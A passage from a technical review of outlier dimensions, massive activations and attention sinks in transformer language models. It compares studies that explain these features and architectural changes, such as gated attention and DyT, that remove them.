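| Separator token after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 378 |
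| Separator after every sentence, with many frequent words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% | 362 |

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that token frequency contributes to the outliers and that the separator is part of this effect. The third model supports the claim about frequency, since evening out word frequencies nearly removed the dependence on any single coordinate. But random replacements also destroy much of the structure of the text, and the model is worse overall, which the researchers acknowledge could explain the smaller effect. The second model is evidence against a simple role for the separator. It was trained on about a tenth as many separators as the first model, yet removing its outlier did more than twice as much damage. They suggest that it relied more heavily on one coordinate because it had only one damaging outlier, while the first model had two. This explanation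 is hard to check with a single training run for each kind of text.

Puccetti and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Macocco and colleagues. Removing outliers makes BERT predict frequent words more often, but makes most of the newer models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. Where the dimensions are removed probably matters too. Puccetti and colleagues removed them from every layer, which damages the whole computation, and a model that can no longer use the context well may predict common words instead. Removing dimensions from only the last layer leaves the earlier computation intact and eliminates only their direct contribution to the output. Both results can therefore be right, and the BERT result alone does not show that BERT's outliers favour rare words.

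### Position

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, attributed the same two RoBERTa coordinates to position. BERT and RoBERTa add a learned position vector to each token's initial vector. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards and in every hidden state they examined. Coordinate 77 is the smallest entry in 88% of the hidden states. In BERT, they found one outlier, coordinate 557, which is the smallest entry in nearly 97% of hidden states. It differs from coordinates 308 and 381, perhaps because they used a different copy of BERT or because looking for the smallest entry selects a different coordinate.

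A coordinate can come from the position vectors without encoding a token's position. If coordinate 588 is the largest entry at nearly every position, only differences in its size could distinguish one position from another. The connection is even weaker in BERT, where only the first position's vector has the outlier. LayerNorm cannot copy a value between tokens, although Luo and colleagues argue that it carries the outlier to the other tokens. Its learned bias can give every token a large value at that coordinate, but that value would be the same for every token and contain no information about position.

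They also trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position from its hidden state. They measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of the coordinate times its classifier weight. The outliers had the highest contributions in all layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the classifier had no bias term, and a large constant coordinate can serve as one. Such a bias could, for example, help the classifier favor early positions, which are more common because many sentences are short. Shuffling each outlier's values between tokens would show whether the classifier uses their variation.

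The most direct test was to train RoBERTa with and without position vectors. The standard version developed an outlier at coordinate 81, which was the largest entry in about 83% of its hidden states. The version without position vectors developed no such outlier. However, its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the standard version, because it could not use word order. The outlier may therefore be missing because the model had no position vectors or because it learned little about language.

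Puccetti and colleagues suggest that word frequency and position may both play a role, since the two outliers in each model matter at different depths. But neither can explain outliers in every model. GPT-J adds no position vectors to the hidden state, yet Dettmers and colleagues found six outlier features in it. The Vision Transformer that Puccetti and colleagues tested processes image patches, which have no word frequencies, but removing its two outlier dimensions together still lowers accuracy.

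### Class labels after fine-tuning

If a coordinate contains information about the text, its variation should be useful by itself. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) tested this in eight models fine-tuned on five binary GLUE tasks. It defined an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average variance. This excludes dimensions that are large but constant, since their variance is zero.

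In each fine-tuned model, they took the dimension with the highest variance and classified each input by whether its value in that dimension was above or below a threshold. They used training data to set the threshold and decide which answer each side stood for, then compared the results with the full model's on validation data. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Model | Full model | One dimension | Relative loss |
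|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 7.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.3% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% |

In GPT-2, one number per text does almost as well as the complete vector. Rudman and colleagues count the first four models as having task knowledge in this dimension and the other four as lacking it. The boundary is not very clear, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-70M have similar average losses. Pythia-410M's result depends strongly on the task. The single dimension matches the full model on QNLI but scores 47.7% on RTE, no better than guessing, while the full model reaches 71.9%.

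The dimension with the highest variance is not always the most useful one. In BERT, predicting from that dimension alone loses 22.7% of the full model's accuracy on QNLI, while predicting from the dimension with the fifth-highest variance loses only 0.6%. Rudman and colleagues warn against generalizing from one model to others, as earlier work on BERT and RoBERTa had often done.

The experiment shows which dimensions hold the answer after fine-tuning, but those dimensions may have had a different role before. Fine-tuning for a yes-or-no task pushes the two groups of texts apart, which gives a dimension that separates them well a high variance. GPT-2's three main outlier dimensions existed before fine-tuning, so training evidently reused them. The task may not have needed these particular dimensions, though. BERT learned the GLUE tasks almost as well after Kovaleva and colleagues had removed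 its two outliers, so fine-tuning can put the answer in other dimensions.

### The subject of a text

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, looked for information in models that were not fine-tuned for each task. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the models on 57 subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each subject, they ranked the coordinates by how much zeroing them hurt performance.

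| Coordinate set to zero | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Most damaging | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| Second | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Fifth | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| Tenth | 52.4% | 69.0% |
| Hundredth | 54.3% | 72.0% |

Ablating the most damaging coordinate lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have stopped producing valid answers altogether. The smaller drops are less certain because each score uses 50 questions per subject, and choosing the worst of thousands of coordinates on those same questions exaggerates the damage.

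Roh and colleagues then ranked the coordinates by average activation on a separate set of questions, without measuring any damage. The 100 highest-ranked coordinates included, on average, 89% of the ten most damaging ones. Zeroing the highest-ranked coordinate lowered performance by an average of 11.4%. This result avoids the same selection effect and supports a link between activation size and importance in these models.

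In Gemma-2-2B, the tokens with the highest activations on a coordinate indicate what it responds to. Coordinate 2106 responds to terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in a biology question, and 73% of its top 100 tokens in a set of biology questions were biological terms. Coordinate 1046 responds to numbers, variables and operators in mathematics, and coordinate 1068 responds mainly to function words such as "the" and "is". Coordinate 334 ranks highest in both biology and mathematics and seems to follow the topic. Biological terms make up 84% of its top tokens in biology, and mathematical terms make up 53% in mathematics.

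These percentages would be more informative alongside the share of such terms in the questions as a whole, since biology questions already contain many biological words. The evidence is stronger for coordinates 1046 and 2106, because their preference disappears in the other subject. It is less clear for coordinate 334, whose value within one biology question is 147 at "biology" and 138 at "Krebs", but also 132 at "school" and 130 at "harvested".

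Coordinate 334 has a value of 2,048 at the start-of-sequence token. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B does badly without its massive activations, so much of the damage from zeroing the coordinate everywhere could come from that one token. The damage would then reflect a missing constant in attention and be little evidence about knowledge of biology. Zeroing the coordinate only at the start token, and then only at the other tokens, would separate the two effects.

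### Constants and information in the same model

Several of these accounts can be true of the same model. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations supply a constant to attention from layer 2 until layer 31 largely cancels them. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer of their eight models, so the last-layer outliers that favour frequent words are a separate phenomenon. The high-variance dimensions that Rudman and colleagues studied also differ, because fine-tuning has adapted them to a new task.

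A single coordinate can have two functions. For example, coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B could provide a constant at the start token and vary with the topic at later tokens. An average over all tokens would describe neither the constant nor the later values well. Mean replacement on such a coordinate therefore needs one average for the start token and another for the rest. Otherwise, it would change the constant while removing the variation.

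Researchers disagree about the outlier dimensions of BERT and RoBERTa, attributing the same coordinates to either frequency or position. Both explanations rest mainly on correlations and on retrained models that were also worse at predicting text. These coordinates may instead be mostly constants set by the LayerNorm biases, as the large bias and small scale at coordinate 381 in BERT's layer 11 suggest. Zeroing a constant could still cause the large losses, and the correlations with frequency could come from small variations that the model does not use.

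## Training models that do not need outliers

If massive activations supply a constant to attention, a model with that constant built in should not develop them. Researchers have tested this and similar ideas by changing a model's design before training and comparing it with a standard model. Several of the changed models develop no massive activations and predict text as well as the standard models, which is the strongest evidence against the view that transformers in general need them.

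### A built-in key and value for attention

Sun and colleagues gave every attention head of GPT-2 one extra key vector and one extra value vector $v'$, both learned during training. Together they act like an additional token that every position can attend to, but they belong to the model and not to the text. If token $t$ gives this slot a weight of $b_t$, and $r_t$ is the weighted average of the real tokens' value vectors, the output is

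$$o_t = b_t\,v' + (1-b_t)\,r_t .$$

This has the same form as the earlier decomposition for LLaMA2, with $v'$ in place of the value vector shared by the tokens with massive activations.

They trained three versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the extra key and value. Only the third had no massive activations. Its largest values rose gradually with depth, and most of its attention went to the extra slot, even in the first layer. All three versions scored 3.04 on validation text. (The paper calls this figure perplexity, but it must be the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.)

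Three simpler changes did not prevent massive activations. The first fixed the extra key and value at zero, which makes the output $(1-b_t)\,r_t$, so a head can shrink its output but cannot add a constant. The second added a learned vector directly to the output, giving $r_t + v'$, which has a constant but no shrinking. The third added a learned bonus to the score between each pair of positions, which can favour the first token but supplies no new value vector. Massive activations may therefore provide both the constant and the shrinking. The zero-key result is less conclusive than the others because a zero key also fixes the slot's score at zero, which makes it harder for a head to move attention there.

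Owen and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens. The extra key and value again greatly reduced the largest activations. The model had the same validation loss as the standard version but scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation.

They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-type model on 100 billion tokens and tried several other changes. Weight rescaling keeps the spread of the weights close to a chosen value during training. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces each normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. The ratios below are approximate because the published medians are given to only one decimal place.

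| Change | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Extra key and value | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Extra key and value, weight rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| DyT, weight rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

Owen and colleagues conclude that the extra key and value do not work in this model, because the largest activation did not shrink. But the model no longer has massive activations by their own definition, because the ordinary values grew roughly fourfold and the ratio of the largest activation to them fell below 1,000. This is an improvement for quantization, but it differs from the result in GPT-2, where the large values themselves disappeared.

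The attention patterns help explain the difference. In the Llama-type model, heads attended mainly to the extra slot, a built-in constant, only in layers 3 to 6, and then returned to the start-of-sequence token. Having a start token cannot fully explain the difference, because Owen and colleagues also placed one before every document when they trained GPT-2.

Weight rescaling gave the best accuracy, both alone and together with the extra key and value. The other four models differed in accuracy by less than one point, and another training run could easily reverse those differences. Attention still concentrated on one or two tokens in every version.

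### Gates that let a head do less

Softmax cannot give a token a weight of exactly zero. A head that should contribute almost nothing needs large gaps between its scores, so that nearly all the attention goes to a token with a negligible value vector. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two ways around this in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips them back to it, so moderate scores can produce weights of exactly zero. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. According to Vemula, these changes shrink the outliers enough for low-bit quantization.

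A group led by Alibaba's Qwen team tested gating in larger language models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). In its usual form the gate depends on the token's current normalized hidden state $x_t$:

$$o'_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_t)\odot o_t .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Sun, Canziani and colleagues then tested several kinds of gate in Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. "Sinks" in the table is the share of attention heads that form an attention sink.

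| The gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Perplexity | Sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
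| Position in the text | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Initial token vector | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only the gates that depend on the current hidden state bring the largest activation down to a few hundred. The other gates roughly halve it and leave most of the sinks in place. These results suggest that standard heads use sinks to vary the strength of their output with the context, the second effect in the decomposition above, because a constant gate should have been enough if each head needed only a fixed adjustment. With one gate for each token, nearly a third of the heads still have sinks even though the large values mostly disappear.

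These gates have less effect on outlier dimensions. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention. It has no prominent massive activations (its largest activation is only 38.5), but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all others across tokens. They call such a coordinate a residual sink, and it fits this report's description of an outlier dimension. They also found residual sinks in DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 has a massive activation at the first token and is also large at most other tokens, so massive activations and outlier dimensions can share a coordinate, which they do not in LLaMA2.

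The evidence on GPT-OSS is contradictory. Qiu and colleagues write that its learned extra scores remove attention sinks from the real tokens, but in a figure caption they describe sinks of varying strength in all the models shown. The caption agrees with what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found.

### Outliers as a way to rescale other coordinates

Qiu and colleagues propose a single explanation for attention sinks and outlier dimensions. Each enlarges the denominator of a normalization step (softmax for sinks, RMSNorm for outlier dimensions), which shrinks the step's other outputs. Qiu calls outliers "essential mechanisms" for this rescaling in the abstract of a talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*.

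For RMSNorm, suppose one coordinate has the value $c$ and all the others together form a vector of length $\rho$. With learned scales of 1 for the ordinary coordinates, their normalized length is

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2+c^2}} .$$

In a vector of 4,096 coordinates whose ordinary entries have a size of 1, $\rho$ is 64. An outlier of 64 shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.71 after normalization, and an outlier of 300 shrinks them to 0.21. The outlier of 300 would come out at about 63, but a small learned scale can suppress it. Qiu and colleagues found such a scale in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, where the scale for the outlier dimension, coordinate 304, falls as low as 0.004 while most others stay close to 1. At that scale, the outlier of 300 would reach the next block as about 0.25. The account therefore explains how a coordinate can matter a great deal even though its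 own value barely reaches the next block.

A constant outlier can preserve information about the length of a hidden state that RMSNorm would otherwise discard. The learned scales cannot do this, because they apply the same factors to every token. Without the outlier, the normalized length is $\sqrt{d}$ for every token, whatever $\rho$ is. With an outlier of 300, doubling the size of a token's ordinary entries from 1 to 2 raises their normalized size from 0.21 to 0.39, so most of the difference survives normalization. Replacing the outlier with its average would leave this effect intact, so a harmless mean replacement would not refute the rescaling account.

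Qiu and colleagues prove that, when the learned scale at the outlier's coordinate is small, the upper limit on the normalized length falls as the outlier grows, so a model can rescale in this way. To test whether this matters in training, they trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and constrained the outliers in different ways.

| Change | Gated attention | Largest activation | Final loss |
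|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip at 1,000 | no | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip at 100 or at 10 | no | – | training failed |
| None | yes | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Clip at 1,000 | yes | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Clip at 10 | yes | 10 | 1.960 |
| DyT in place of RMSNorm | no | 73 | 2.216 |
| DyT in place of RMSNorm | yes | 32 | 2.041 |
| DyT followed by a gate | yes | 53 | 1.969 |
| Learned factors before RMSNorm | yes | 640 | 1.954 |
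| RMSNorm followed by a gate | yes | 430 | 1.951 |

In the standard model, clipping the hidden state at 1,000 causes frequent loss spikes during training and slightly worsens the final result. Lower limits make training fail early. Qiu and colleagues see this as evidence that the model needs to rescale through its outliers. But a hard clip also normally passes no gradient back through the values it cuts off, so training might fail even if rescaling did not matter.

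With gated attention, limiting values to 10 raises the loss by only 0.003, or about 0.3% in perplexity. The resulting model still reaches a lower loss than the standard model, which has values of 6,000 (1.960 compared with 1.964). The table lists only one loss for each design, and differences this small may not reappear in a second run. But the table supports the paper's subtitle, which calls the rescaling "essential for transformer training", only if "essential" just means that some part of the model must be able to rescale.

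Changing the activation function in the feed-forward block gives a similar result. When Qiu and colleagues replaced SiLU with a sigmoid, whose output cannot exceed 1, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300 and the loss rose by 0.011. When both models used gated attention, the sigmoid version's loss was 0.002 lower. The effect of smaller outliers on the loss thus depended on whether the model had another way to adjust its outputs.

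Outlier dimensions can also form without softmax attention. A model with linear attention, which does not normalize the weights across tokens, had outlier dimensions but no massive activations. Its largest activation was 510, and its loss of 1.933 was lower than the standard model's.

### Moving the outlier into the parameters

The last two rows of the table show two ways to provide rescaling without large values in the hidden state. One multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $a_j$ before normalization:

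$$y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(a\odot x).$$

A coordinate of ordinary size can then become large just before the normalization and control the denominator. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, this change lowers the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. The outlier now occurs inside the normalization step instead of in the hidden state. The factor for coordinate 1326 reaches 7.19, which amplifies that coordinate and enlarges the denominator, shrinking the other coordinates. The usual learned scale after normalization, which is 0.06 for this coordinate, then suppresses it.

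The other design puts a gate after the normalization:

$$y' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(W_2\,\mathrm{swish}(W_1 y)\bigr)\odot y .$$

Swish is another name for SiLU. The matrices pass through only 16 intermediate values, so the gates add 3.7 million parameters, which is about 0.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model, not 2% as stated in the paper. In the models with gates, the learned scales no longer strongly suppress any one coordinate.

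Qiu and colleagues tested both designs in two larger models that already had gated attention. The scores are averages over eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual skills. The last column shows the score after quantizing weights and activations to 4 bits.

| Model | Design | 16-bit score | 4-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4B, 1.2 trillion tokens | gated attention only | 41.7 | – |
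| 7.4B | learned factors added | 42.9 | – |
| 7.4B | gate after RMSNorm added | 43.1 | – |
| 24.6B, 500 billion tokens | gated attention only | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| 24.6B | learned factors added | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| 24.6B | gate after RMSNorm added | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The gate after RMSNorm improves the larger model by about two points. More than a third of that gain comes from a single mathematics test, on which the score rises from 53.9 to 62.7. The improvement seems to come from the finer control allowed by a separate gate value for each coordinate, and probably not from smaller outliers. When Qiu and colleagues used one gate value for the whole vector instead, the outlier dimensions shrank by a similar amount, but performance stayed close to that of the model without the gate. This also means the model could do without large outlier dimensions with no clear loss in performance.

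The quantization results are also mixed. At 4 bits, the model with gates after RMSNorm loses 1.4 points and the model with only gated attention loses 1.8. Most of the RMSNorm-gated model's lead at 4 bits already existed at 16 bits. The number format also limits the harm from outliers, since every group of 16 weights has its own scale. The model with learned factors loses the most, 3.2 points, although its hidden state has smaller outliers than the model with only gated attention. Its large values reappear inside the normalization, so small values in the hidden state are not enough to make a model easy to quantize.

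### Conflicting results without normalization

DyT computes $\gamma_j\tanh(\alpha x_j)+\beta_j$ for each coordinate, so no coordinate can rescale another. If transformers need outliers to rescale, DyT should hurt them. Three groups have tested this:

| Study | Model | Largest activation, RMSNorm and DyT | Result, RMSNorm and DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 2B | 6,000 and 73 | perplexity 7.1 and 9.2 |
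| Owen and colleagues | 1B | 1,416 and 47 | accuracy 50.3% and 49.9% |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7B | 3,818 and 153 | perplexity 10.1 and 10.0 |

DyT removes the largest values in all three studies, but it does serious harm in only one. (The perplexities for Qiu and colleagues follow from their losses.)

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a peak rate of 0.0043. Their DyT model without gates failed at 0.001 and trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard model and changed only the setting under test, so they did not test the rates at which DyT failed. Normalization may therefore matter mainly because it allows faster training. If so, a model might need outliers or a gate only when it is trained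 quickly.

Initialization also matters. Owen and colleagues enlarged the initial token vectors and tuned the spread of the initial weights for DyT, and other spreads made the model drastically worse. Qiu and colleagues describe tuning only the learning rate, so poor initialization could explain part of their large loss, although adding gates to the same design recovered most of it.

Sandwich normalization is a less drastic change that keeps RMSNorm and adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8. A variant that normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side lowered the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. The share of heads with sinks hardly changed in either case.

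Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that the second normalization limits what each block can add to the hidden state. However, large learned scales can loosen this limit. Google's Gemma 3 models also normalize before and after each block, and Owen and colleagues note that activations in these models can exceed 65,536, the upper limit of a common 16-bit number format. They cite an analysis that traced these values to the output normalization.

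Sinks can also become rare while massive activations grow. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models on long texts but counted the loss only at later positions, so the models were never trained to predict a word from a short context.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
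| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The largest activation grows about tenfold in three of these models, although far fewer heads form sinks, so large activations do not serve only to create sinks. Together with the results for DyT and sandwich normalization, this supports the conclusion of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that either large activations or attention sinks can disappear without harming language modelling.

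Their conclusion does not contradict all of the rescaling account, because the two papers mostly measure different outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report one maximum for each model, and a model with a maximum of 92 or 202 could still have a coordinate that is several times larger than the rest at every token. Qwen3-Next has such a coordinate, and its maximum is 38.5. The March 2026 experiments show that a good 7-billion-parameter model can do without massive activations, but not that it can do without outlier dimensions. The best evidence that a model can do without outlier dimensions is the set of models with gates after RMSNorm.

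### Weight decay and the optimizer

The size of the outliers depends on a model's training as well as its design. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian et al., 2023) studied training choices including weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every step, and gradient clipping, which limits the size of unusually large updates.

Weight decay had a similar effect in the 7-billion-parameter runs. Without it, the largest activation was 12,275, about three times that of the standard model, and perplexity was worse (10.4 compared with 10.1). Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion halved the largest activation to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5. A larger outlier therefore does not indicate a better model. However, some settings that reduce outliers also worsen perplexity. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the attention heads much smaller, the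 largest activation fell to 291, but perplexity rose to 11.3.

Another explanation for outliers concerns Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. It addresses why training puts large values on single coordinates, which the rotation methods left open. Once the learned scales are merged into the weight matrices, a rotated network computes the same function as the original, so the architecture gives little reason to prefer one direction of the hidden state over another.

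Plain gradient descent would not introduce such a preference. If $W$ is a weight matrix, $G$ its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate, rotating the hidden state turns $W$ into $WQ$ and $G$ into $GQ$, and the update gives

$$WQ - \eta\,GQ = (W-\eta G)\,Q .$$

The rotated model therefore remains a rotated copy of the original throughout training. Adam, however, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Rotating the gradient before this division gives a different result from rotating it afterward, so Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

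Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) and concluded that Adam probably causes outliers to favor single coordinates. The learned scales of the normalization could also cause this, since each acts on one coordinate. But Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which outliers persisted without those scales. Park and colleagues replaced Adam when they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and it did not develop the usual outliers, which fits the explanation. However, their recipe, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), also changed the normalization and the token embeddings, so the result does not isolate the effect of the optimizer.

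Adam is not sufficient to produce very large values. Qiu and colleagues used it for their models with gates, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a close variant, AdamW, for theirs. It is plausible that the architecture determines whether training produces a large component of the hidden state, and that Adam helps determine where it lies.

### A separate channel for the answer

The main counter-evidence comes from Vemula's experiment with models of 160 and 290 million parameters. In a standard transformer, the layers use the hidden state as working memory, and the final prediction is also computed from it. Vemula reasoned that outliers might be a makeshift way to reconcile these conflicting roles, by providing a stable channel inside a vector that every layer can overwrite.

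He therefore split the hidden state in two. The layers read from, write to and erase from a scratch channel $D$. A second channel $C$ starts at zero, and each layer can only add to it:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

The gate $c_\ell$, between 0 and 1, controls how much each layer adds, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model predicts from $C$ alone.

The table shows the models with 290 million parameters. The second column gives the average size of the largest coordinate relative to the median coordinate. Persistence is the share of layers in which the most prominent coordinate ranks first. Start-token concentration is that coordinate's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

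| Channel | Largest relative to median | Persistence | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hidden state | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Answer channel $C$ | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| $C$, with a penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |
| Scratch channel $D$ | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |

An outlier still formed in $C$, concentrated on the first token. Making the penalty on adding to $C$ six times stronger made the outlier more concentrated. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the feature wherever they read out their answer, and he takes this as evidence that the feature has a function.

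More simply, the outlier may have formed in $D$ for the usual reasons and passed into $C$ with everything else. This is possible because $P$ starts as the identity map, so $C$ begins training as a weighted sum of copies of $D$. Coordinate 22 is the most prominent in both channels, and it is less prominent in $C$ than in $D$. The change also leaves in place the causes that the other experiments point to, since the model still has ordinary softmax attention and RMSNorm.

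The rise in persistence under the penalty may be partly due to smaller layer updates. If the layers add less to $C$, it changes less from one layer to the next, so the same coordinate tends to stay the largest. This does not explain the rise in concentration.

The baseline is also weak, because the standard model of that size has no first-token outlier for the answer channel to rebuild. Its outlier has a concentration of 1.01, so it is about as large at the first token as elsewhere. All the ratios are far below the factor of about 1,000 that defines a massive activation. The 290-million-parameter models also predict text worse than the smaller ones (a perplexity of about 56 compared with 41), which suggests that they needed more training. Vemula lists the small scale and the single training run per design among the limitations. Most importantly, he did not remove the outlier from $C$ to see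 whether the model needs it.

### Dependence in one model and necessity in all

A gated model with 7 billion parameters never develops values as large as those in LLaMA2-7B, and it predicts text as well as its standard counterpart. This is no reason to expect that LLaMA2-7B would perform well without its large values, because its later layers learned to work with them.

Models trained without outliers may still need the function that outliers serve. In GPT-2 with a built-in key and value, most attention still goes to a single slot that is unrelated to the text. In the model with learned factors, the large value still appears briefly inside each normalization. Zeroing that slot or resetting those factors after training might do as much damage as zeroing a massive activation does in LLaMA2-7B, but none of these studies reports such a test. The retraining experiments therefore show that a transformer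 can perform well without very large values in its hidden state, but they leave open whether it can do so without the constant or the rescaling that those values provide.

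## Treating outlier dimensions in the analysis of representations

Most released models have outlier dimensions, so anyone who studies their hidden states has to decide how to treat these dimensions. The usual measures of similarity, distance and variance are sums over all coordinates, and a few very large coordinates can supply nearly the whole sum. A result computed from 768 coordinates may therefore reflect only two or three of them.

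### How one shared coordinate produces a high cosine

Researchers often compare two hidden states $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Take two vectors with 768 coordinates and set 767 of them to +1 or −1 by separate coin flips. The vectors are unrelated, and their cosine will usually lie between −0.07 and 0.07. Now give both vectors the same value $c$ in the remaining coordinate. The coin-flip coordinates still add almost nothing to the sum, so

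$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{c^2}{c^2 + 767}.$$

| Shared entry $c$ | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 180 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate cosine | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If every token has the same value in this coordinate, subtracting the average vector removes it and the cosine returns to about zero. If the coordinate varies, it can still dominate the cosine after subtraction. Suppose its average is 180 and its values for the two tokens are 150 and 210. Subtraction leaves −30 and 30, and the cosine is about −0.54, so two unrelated vectors look partly opposed. Standardizing solves this by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over many tokens, which puts the large coordinate on the same scale as the others.

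### How few coordinates determine similarity in real models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine. For coordinate $i$, the contribution is

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and the contributions of all coordinates add up to the cosine itself. They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in every layer of four models with 768 coordinates. The table shows the layer with the highest average cosine in each model.

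| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the next two | $r^2$, one removed | $r^2$, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 20.9% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 28.2% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The average cosine similarity between the representations of two random tokens in XLNet is 0.98, and a single coordinate accounts for nearly all of it. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, the average is at most 0.13, and no coordinate contributes more than about 11% of it.

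A coordinate can raise every cosine by a similar amount without changing which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines, and calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain. GPT-2's largest coordinate supplies 76% of the average cosine, but removing it leaves 82% of the variation explained, so it acts mostly as a constant. In BERT's layer 11, removing one coordinate leaves only 5%. Which tokens look similar there depends almost entirely on that coordinate. (The paper prints the same values for removing three and five coordinates in every transformer, which is probably an error, so the last column may refer to five.)

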